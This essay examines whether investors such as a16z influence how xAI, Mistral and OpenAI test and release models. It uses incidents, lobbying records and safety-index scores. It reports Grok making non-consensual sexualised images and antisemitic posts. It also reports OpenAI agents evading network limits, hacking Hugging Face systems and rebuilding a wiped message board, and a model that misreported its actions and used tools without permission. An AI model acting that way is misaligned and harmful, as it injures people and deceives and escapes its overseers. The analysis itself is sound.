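Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users publicly on the social network X, which xAI has owned since March 2025. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out* points out that people can't call ChatGPT or Google's Gemini into a public post this way, so Grok's worst answers reach more people.

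In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and also cast doubt on the Holocaust. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. On 4 July Elon Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Four days later Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and told one user how to break into another's house, according to Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025). Semafor's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) reports that Grok also threatened the Turkish president.

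In the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked xAI which safety tests it completed before each update, and whether it had followed a different process in May. xAI had published little that could answer these questions. In 2024 it was one of 16 companies that promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It produced a draft on time and said a final version would follow within three months, but missed that deadline. On 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts, it released its strongest model, Grok 4, without a model card, the document in which a lab reports its tests. It published the card and the final framework six weeks later, on 20 August.

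The largest failure began in late December 2025, when X users found that a new image tool would undress people in photographs. A New York Times analysis (2026) found that within days Grok had made more sexualised images of people without their consent than other websites had collected. Some showed children as young as ten. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, told Fortune that she had replied to Grok that she did not consent. Grok acknowledged this, then made more explicit images of her (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk's xAI*).

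An apology on Grok's account blamed lapses in its safeguards, but the images of children continued for days. French ministers reported the material to prosecutors, and regulators in Australia, India and Malaysia opened investigations, according to Anews' *Elon Musk's xAI raises $20B amid Grok AI deepfake controversy* (2026). xAI later promised to stop the practice, but Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

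Employees who spoke to reporters attributed the loosening of Grok's limits to Musk. In The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, they describe training Grok for sexual conversations and suspecting that the company would produce anything that kept users. After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk was constantly in the office and sometimes slept there. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that he laughed at some of the altered images and praised the rise in X's user numbers. None of these accounts mentions an investor who asked for looser limits.

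### The money that followed

Each of these episodes came shortly before, or during, a large transaction.

| Episode | Money |
|---|---|
| May 2025: "white genocide" and Holocaust denial | Sequoia and other venture firms bought about $250 million of shares in a tender offer |
| July 2025: posts praising Hitler | The Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth nearly $200 million a week later |
| January 2026: sexualised images | xAI raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than it had sought, at a $230 billion valuation |
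| February 2026: investigations under way | SpaceX bought xAI at a $250 billion valuation |
| June 2026: sexualised deepfakes still on Grok | SpaceX raised $75 billion in its listing |

Gizmodo's *VC Men Pour $250 Million Into Musk's 'White Genocide'-Obsessed AI Business* covers the first dispute, at xAI. The venture firms bought shares through a tender offer, which does not fund the lab's work, but they could easily have waited.

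The January 2026 round is weaker evidence than its timing suggests. xAI had been seeking the money for months, according to Antena 3's *xAI, compania lui Elon Musk, atrage 20 de miliarde de dolari*, so many of the investors had probably decided to buy before the image tool existed. They could still have asked for a delay or a promise about safeguards. If any did, it had no visible effect, since xAI boasted about the speed of its image generator when it announced the round, as Gizmodo noted.

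Most of the named investors in xAI's $20 billion Series E were not techno-optimist venture firms. *xAI Raises $20B Series E* (StorageNewsletter, 2026), which reproduces the press release, lists Valor, StepStone, Fidelity, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, MGX and Baron Capital, with Nvidia and Cisco as strategic investors. a16z and Sequoia may have been among the unnamed "key partners" it also mentions, but xAI did not depend on them to fill the round.

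### Why the investors kept quiet

During the Grok deepfake scandal, The Atlantic asked several of xAI's leading investors for comment, and they said nothing. Nvidia, Google, Apple, Oracle and AMD, which supply xAI with infrastructure, were also silent, according to techyes' *The latest on Grok's gross AI deepfakes problem*, which copies an item from The Verge.

The investors may have kept quiet because they approved. Andreessen regards much safety work as censorship, so a16z had less reason than most to mind a permissive chatbot. The firm has tolerated similar harm elsewhere. Johnston lists among a16z's investments a platform that hosts thousands of deepfake models, 96% of which target identifiable women. But Fidelity and Nvidia, which have never campaigned against content limits, were just as quiet.

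Lack of leverage better explains how most investors responded. Musk controlled the company, and the funding round grew by a third, so other buyers were ready to replace anyone who complained. Some investors also trust Musk. Antonio Gracias of Valor has made a lot of money with Musk's companies and had little reason to think a scandal would change that.

Investors' lack of power can't fully explain their silence, because OpenAI's investors had no votes over its board in 2023 and still campaigned for Sam Altman's return. His dismissal threatened the value of their shares, whereas xAI's investors faced no such threat from its scandals. After the Hitler posts, American agencies announced no investigations and advertisers stayed on X, according to The Forward. Buyers in xAI's January round had a paper gain of about 9% within four weeks, when SpaceX bought the company, although the price was not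 independent because Musk ran both companies. On this evidence, investors speak up when their money is at risk, whatever they believe about AI.

Safety failures have since had greater consequences for the company. In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over the images, and Virginia alleged that the company had seen "a market opportunity for more profits" in allowing them. Harrison Dupré writes that SpaceX responded with a long statement about protecting children, in a far more serious tone than Musk had taken in January. If the lawsuits become expensive, investors will have a financial reason to ask for stronger safeguards, and what they do then will be better evidence of their position on safety than their silence so far.

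Musk already wanted a less restricted chatbot before a16z invested in xAI. In April 2023 he complained that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct and said he would build an alternative. When xAI introduced Grok that November, it advertised that Grok would answer "spicy" questions that other systems refused. a16z invested the next year, knowing what kind of product xAI was building. At most, it backed a founder who already agreed with it. xAI could also have raised the money elsewhere, so there is little sign that it would have been more careful without a16z.

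### Mistral's open releases

Mistral's founders had also settled their approach before a16z invested. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where Lample had worked on LLaMA, a family of models that outside researchers could download. Testifying under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, Mensch said the three had expected a few companies to dominate AI and had given their first models away to prevent this. He called this a technique for displacing established companies, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026).

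In September 2023 Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a download link on X. Mistral said in its announcement that the model had no moderation mechanism, and invited other developers to help add one. Paul Röttger, a researcher who tests model safety, wrote after trying it for 20 minutes that few new models were so ready to follow malicious instructions. Two weeks later Mistral published a technical paper with a short text that developers could put before a user's question. Mistral reported that with this text in place the model refused all 175 harmful requests in a test, but anyone who downloaded the model could leave the text out.

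a16z gave openness as a reason to invest. In its announcement, which ITPro's *Why Mistral AI could be Europe's answer to US dominance* quotes, the firm said that open models let developers build "cheaper, faster, and safer software infrastructure". That is a real argument about safety, since outsiders can inspect an open model and repair its faults. It is less convincing for a model released with no safeguards and few test results.

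### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted uses of AI by risk. ChatGPT changed the debate because the model behind it had no single use. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on the companies that build such models, regardless of how customers used them.

Mistral had unusual access to officials for a company of 22 people while it fought these duties. Within about two months of its founding, its representatives had met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. President Macron also invited Mistral to dinner. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the government announce a policy based on it the next.

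Much of that access came through Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been Macron's digital minister until May 2022. Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* reports that the French ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies for three years. He nevertheless held Mistral shares through his consulting firm and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. Press reports valued the shares at €23 million, which would be a little over 1% of Mistral at the valuation set by a16z's round. PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) reports that French senators criticised him in December 2023. His successor as minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, denied any impropriety.

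Critics often contrast O's lobbying with a 2022 speech in which he said, as minister, that "we need more regulation". He told the same parliamentary inquiry that his position had not changed at all, and that the rules he opposed had entered the text only in September 2023 (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026)). That date can't be quite right, because he helped start an open letter from 150 companies against the Parliament's version in June 2023. His account is otherwise plausible, since the draft he knew as a minister regulated uses of AI, and he still wants strict rules for those. He told the inquiry that he regretted the recent delay to the rules for high-risk AI, including products for children, although his own new company makes such products and would save money from the delay.

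O argued that governments do not regulate hammers but do punish people who hit others with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, who was questioning him, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. O also said that developers need an authorisation once a model's training passes a certain amount of computing, but the Act only requires them to notify the Commission.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The deal negotiators reached on 8 December kept transparency rules for all such models and reserved the heavier safety duties for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a level that Corporate Europe Observatory thought only GPT-4 had then reached. The Act also exempted open models below the threshold from some of the paperwork. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable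 for us".

Mistral released its next open model, Mixtral, on the day of the deal, again by posting only a download link. Two days later it announced €385 million in new funding, led by a16z, at a valuation of €2 billion (AFP's *French AI start-up Mistral AI raises 385 mn euros* (2023)). Anjney Midha, who would campaign against California's SB 1047 the next summer, joined Mistral's board on behalf of a16z.

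The two announcements came so close together that a16z must have been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying. It could have encouraged the lobbying, and Mistral could have guessed what an American accelerationist wanted to hear. But Mistral's German competitor Aleph Alpha, backed mostly by German industrial companies, took the same position without a16z. In lobbying papers obtained by the group LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha asked governments to regulate applications, not models. Its executives met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. The two start-ups had different owners but wanted the same thing because the duties would have cost them both money.

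Two other investors are easier to connect with Mistral's lobbying than a16z is:

- Jeannette zu Fürstenberg started the June 2023 letter together with O and the chairman of Airbus. Her fund, La Famiglia, had just invested in Mistral, and it soon merged with General Catalyst, which joined the December round.
- Microsoft was negotiating a partnership with Mistral during the lobbying, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. It invested €15 million in February 2024. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft, which nobody has shown.

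### After a16z invested

Mistral did not move steadily towards a16z's views. a16z had praised the company's openness, but Mistral kept its strongest model closed as soon as there was money in doing so. It announced the model, Mistral Large, in February 2024, eleven weeks after the round, and sold access through Microsoft's cloud.

The record on regulation is mixed. On 3 July 2025 Mensch and the heads of more than 40 European companies sent a letter asking the EU to pause the main obligations of the AI Act for two years. General Catalyst, a Mistral investor, had openly organised the initiative behind the letter, though its public position on regulation is much milder than a16z's. A week later the Commission published a code of practice on how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act, and Mistral was among the first to say it would sign. xAI accepted only the chapter on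 safety and security. Meta, whose board includes Andreessen, refused the code altogether.

EU legislators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI until 2027 and 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready (Hogan Lovells, *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules*, 2026). From 2 December 2026, the same agreement bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), leaked drafts applied the ban even where such images were a foreseeable result of the system but not its purpose, as happened with Grok.

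Five days after the agreement, Mensch told the inquiry that regulation favours large companies, a complaint a16z also makes. He said Mistral needed five people for compliance and could afford them. By his argument, regulation now protects Mistral too, since it has about 1,000 employees. He accused an American competitor of marketing through fear, and claimed that Mistral's models could find every software flaw credited to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Andreessen might have said the same, but so might any executive whose rival was getting attention for a dangerous model. Mensch also mentioned a safety and security team, but described its work mainly in terms of what customers ask for.

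The table sets each lab's positions beside the date of a16z's investment.

| Position | First public sign | a16z's investment |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: a chatbot with fewer limits | April 2023 | 2024 |
| Mistral: no strict duties on models themselves | June 2023 | December 2023 |
| Mistral: publish models openly | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Mistral: keep the strongest model closed | February 2024 | December 2023 |
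| Mistral: delay the AI Act | July 2025 | December 2023 |

Mistral took only the last two of these positions after a16z invested. Closing its strongest model went against what a16z had praised. Its call for delay suited a16z, but dozens of European companies in which the firm held no shares signed the same letter.

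## Whether investors' beliefs show in release decisions

a16z bought shares in xAI and Mistral after the founders had settled their approach to safety. OpenAI has a longer record. a16z reportedly bought OpenAI shares in 2023 and co-led a funding round in March 2026. If the firm's beliefs affect how a lab tests and releases its models, OpenAI should have become less careful as a16z's involvement grew.

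### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, speech and images, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, into about a week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in 2023.

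In the week of the GPT-4o launch, Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team they had led. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported that the team never got that much. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

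a16z is an unlikely cause of either event, since OpenAI's investors could not vote on its directors and a16z had not yet led a round. Leike blamed the company's leaders, and Google's conference gave them a reason to hurry. Return pressure may have played a part, because OpenAI needed money that year and raised $6.6 billion in October.

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous models. A new clause lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment and to keep its own safeguards more protective. The Financial Times reported the same month that testers had days for work that had taken months on earlier models.

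SoftBank had agreed to lead OpenAI's $40 billion round two weeks before the clause appeared, but labs with different owners made similar changes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when a model nears a danger threshold. Anthropic's first funding came from people who feared AI, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. The changes therefore don't follow the owners' beliefs.

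### Two pauses and a cancelled release

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief from a UN scientific panel, write that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider importance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

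On 18 August, twenty weeks after a16z's round closed, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from the results. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run, and later said the run had restarted on 28 August.

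In September another agent got past the filters meant to keep it off the internet and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had not resumed by 29 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions and used outside tools without permission. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported that the model failed on honesty. OpenAI planned to train the same base model further for later versions, so it did not lose everything it had spent.

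Between the two pauses, Altman endorsed Dario Amodei's essay calling for labs to slow down. "We need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and he promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. On 9 September Paul Christiano, one of four safety researchers the old board had considered before it dismissed Altman, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He is one of only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board, according to the critical website *OpenAI Report Card*. The site calls his appointment a public relations move, made about six weeks before a deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general.

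Both companies announced further steps on 30 November. Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, until at least January. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build stronger ones. Later that day Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

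Within six months of taking a16z's money, OpenAI had twice slowed down AI, which Andreessen's manifesto says will cost lives. This is evidence against investors' ideology having a strong effect. But OpenAI's models had also become more dangerous, and it stopped only after they had attacked another company. A lab without an accelerationist shareholder might have stopped in May, when engineers first saw the traffic. That can't be tested, so the order of events doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

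### What investors said about slowing down

Microsoft fought to bring Altman back in 2023, when his dismissal threatened its investment. It held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. In 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly supported independent evaluators and a slower, more deliberate pace. ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* reports that he set one condition, that a handful of organisations must not control the oversight.

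David Sacks, the venture investor who advised Trump on AI until March, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down if their unreleased models were truly dangerous. According to Asianet Newsable, he wrote that they were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He objected to the labs asking for a legal framework to let them coordinate, which he thought could look like extorting the public.

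An accelerationist shareholder who agreed with Sacks could accept a lab's own pause and still spend heavily to stop the government from requiring one. a16z's known actions would fit this position. In October Reuters reported that Leading the Future, which a16z helped fund, was supporting candidates who oppose "heavy-handed" AI regulation while OpenAI's leaders were asking for federal rules. It is unknown what a16z, Khosla Ventures or Thrive told Altman about the pauses, or whether any of them asked him to resume sooner.

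Altman told interviewers that investors' money would not prevent OpenAI from stopping, and that anyone who thought otherwise did not understand the company. He said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, and that a private company could make decisions that did not necessarily serve its business or its shareholders. He had an obvious interest in saying this after the Hugging Face attack, but the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring do support his claim as far as safety decisions go.

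### How independent reviewers rate the labs

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, rates the labs about every six months. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute also sent each company 35 questions.

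Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area and then across the six areas.

The table lists each lab's scores and owners. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

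| Lab | July 2025 | July 2026 | Main owners or backers | a16z stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Founders, Amazon, Google; first funded by safety-motivated investors | None known |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank, venture firms | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Alphabet | No |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes | Andreessen is a director |
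| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | Musk, through SpaceX; venture firms | Yes |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | Founders, ASML, venture firms | Yes |

The three labs that a16z has invested in average 1.09, and the other three average 2.00. The gap of 0.91 is nearly a whole letter grade, in the direction a16z's critics would predict.

The scores partly measure how open a company is with the institute. The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab Z.ai) all rank above the four that did not. Answering is itself an indicator, and the answers give the experts more to credit. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

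xAI's fall has several possible explanations. It skipped the survey for the first time, and the institute had added two indicators since December 2025, one on safety incidents and one on military use. xAI received an F for current harms, the area that contains both. The evidence also covers the months in which Grok made sexualised images of real people.

Mistral told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection is fair for some indicators. For example, the experts consider whether a company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is impossible when anyone can download the model. But the institute also found that Mistral had not published a full safety framework, which openness doesn't explain.

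An accelerationist could object that the index rewards agreement with the institute. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and how the company has lobbied on safety laws. But if investors' beliefs affect a lab mainly through its lobbying, an index that left out lobbying would miss that effect.

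Other ratings offer little independent confirmation. The non-profit SaferAI rates published safety frameworks, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for that part of the index. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, had last been updated in September 2025.

### Why the comparison proves little

Suppose that a16z's money has no effect and that the six labs differ for unrelated reasons. The number of ways to choose which three of the six places go to a16z's labs is

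6! / (3! × 3!) = 20.

Only one of the 20 ways to pick three labs puts all three at the bottom, so even the most extreme ranking possible would arise by chance one time in 20. That is the weakest result that researchers in many fields accept as evidence. The actual ranking is less extreme because OpenAI came second. Three of the 20 picks have a combined score as low as that of a16z's labs, so chance alone would produce a gap this large 15% of the time.

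Meta is hard to classify because Andreessen has one vote on its board but Zuckerberg controls the company. If Meta is grouped with a16z's labs, there are only 15 ways to choose four labs out of six, so the most extreme ranking would occur by chance 1 time in 15. Two of the 15 choices, or about 13%, give a combined score as low as the actual one.

The result also depends on which labs are compared. The institute rated three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, at 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47, and a16z has no known stake in any of them. Including them lowers the average for labs without a16z's money from 2.00 to 1.37 and shrinks the gap between the two groups from 0.91 to 0.28. The scores of OpenAI and Mistral, which both have a16z's money, differ by 1.95.

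Comparing each lab with itself over time avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's score rose by 0.18 between July 2025 and July 2026, a year in which a16z co-led the lab's largest funding round. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also gained 0.18 on average over that year. The round seems to have made no difference to OpenAI's score, but the test is weak. The experts saw only about two months of evidence from after the round, and a16z probably already owned shares before it. The evidence also left out the pauses and the Hugging Face attack, which happened after the institute stopped collecting it.

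Investors also hold shares in competing labs. Amazon is Anthropic's largest strategic investor and owns close to 5% of OpenAI. Sequoia has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which rank first, second and fifth of the six, so its partners' beliefs about AI can't explain why these labs differ so much.

Founders also choose their investors. Anthropic's founders sold shares without general voting rights to Amazon and Google, and Altman asked OpenAI's backers not to fund certain rivals. Musk wanted a less restricted chatbot before a16z invested in xAI. A lab's low score may therefore predate a16z's investment, or even have helped attract the firm.

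Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Those three labs rank highest, so the ranking fits the founders' original motives better than it fits a16z's stakes. But Musk also gave safety as a reason for starting xAI, and founders' stated motives are no easier to verify than investors' beliefs.

### Testing the decisions by their cost

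Actions that cost money are better evidence of conviction than words, but OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to judge by that test because a shareholder who cared only about profit might have made the same decision. The model misreported what it had done and acted without permission, and customers who pay for an agent to work on their own systems would object to both.

The pauses also had commercial reasons. After the Hugging Face attack, another incident could have been very expensive. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and was asking a court to bar it from releasing new models without outside safety checks. In the hypothetical delay, a fund that wanted only profit preferred to wait if skipping the tests raised the chance of a disastrous accident by more than five percentage points. Investors who had just watched OpenAI's agents attack another company could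 have thought the added risk was at least that high.

Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026 had the clearest cost to the company, because it could delay the $35 billion that Amazon had made partly conditional on a listing. If safety was the reason, this was a real sacrifice, since Amazon, OpenAI's largest new investor, had given it a strong incentive to list sooner. But Altman called the timing unwise, and OpenAI had missed its own revenue targets, which is reason enough to wait for a better price.

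Labs give up little by comparison when they publicly support a slower pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and thinks the industry should not police itself. A general slowdown would help a leading company keep its lead, so Altman's endorsement is harder to explain as self-interest than Amodei's, though Altman needed to restore trust in OpenAI.

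Anthropic's delay in November is the strongest case. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it, and he acknowledged that it would hurt Anthropic competitively. The delay came eleven days after the company listed, when shareholders were watching its growth closely. The harm may still be small, because customers can keep buying the existing models and the company had just raised about $80 billion.

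The 14-day wait limits Anthropic's research but not its sales. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every four months and its research stopped during the wait, the rule would lengthen each cycle by about 12%. Staff can keep working with older models, so the actual increase would be smaller. The founders control most of the votes, so the delay is evidence of their convictions but only weak evidence of their shareholders' beliefs.

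Investors who disliked the pauses might have stayed out of OpenAI's latest round, which it was struggling to fill in early December. But investors could also have doubted that a company that had missed its revenue targets was worth 47% more than its March valuation.

### Which records would settle the matter

Documents that state people's reasons would settle more than another ranking of the labs. The table lists the most useful kinds.

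| Record | What it could show | Chance of outsiders seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Board and committee minutes | Whether directors discussed an investor's wishes before a pause or release | Low, unless a court or attorney general demands them |
| Investors' letters to their limited partners | Whether a firm told its backers that it welcomed or opposed a pause | Moderate; some letters leak |
| Side agreements | Rights to information, observer seats or conditions on payments | Low while a lab is private |
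| Court exhibits | Private messages between executives and investors | Good for disputes that reach trial |
| Prospectuses | Holders of more than 5% and the main investor contracts | Good once a lab files publicly |

Court exhibits have been the most revealing source so far. Musk's lawsuit produced Altman's messages about asking investors not to fund competitors, and his exchange with Microsoft about new directors. Florida's case against OpenAI could produce similar evidence about decisions made in 2026, and Oregon's and Virginia's suits against SpaceX could show whether any investor asked about Grok's image tool. But exhibits cover only what the parties dispute, and lawyers choose the ones that help their side.

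Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs write a record before each important decision, such as whether to train, release or keep running a system. It would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still stop it. Staff would later add what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary, and an outside supervisor would read the full text. Detecting investors' influence would also require recording any shareholder request and the reason given for it.

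A written request from a16z for an earlier release would not be enough to show that its beliefs mattered, because an investor that cared only about returns might send the same one. The most telling evidence would be letters about the same decision from two firms with similar stakes, such as a16z and Thrive. If both complained that cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra would lower the price of the next round, return pressure would explain the complaint. If Thrive accepted the cancellation and a16z objected that delay causes deaths, that difference would be a direct sign that ideology affected a16z's position. OpenAI's decision would then show whether the objection had any influence.
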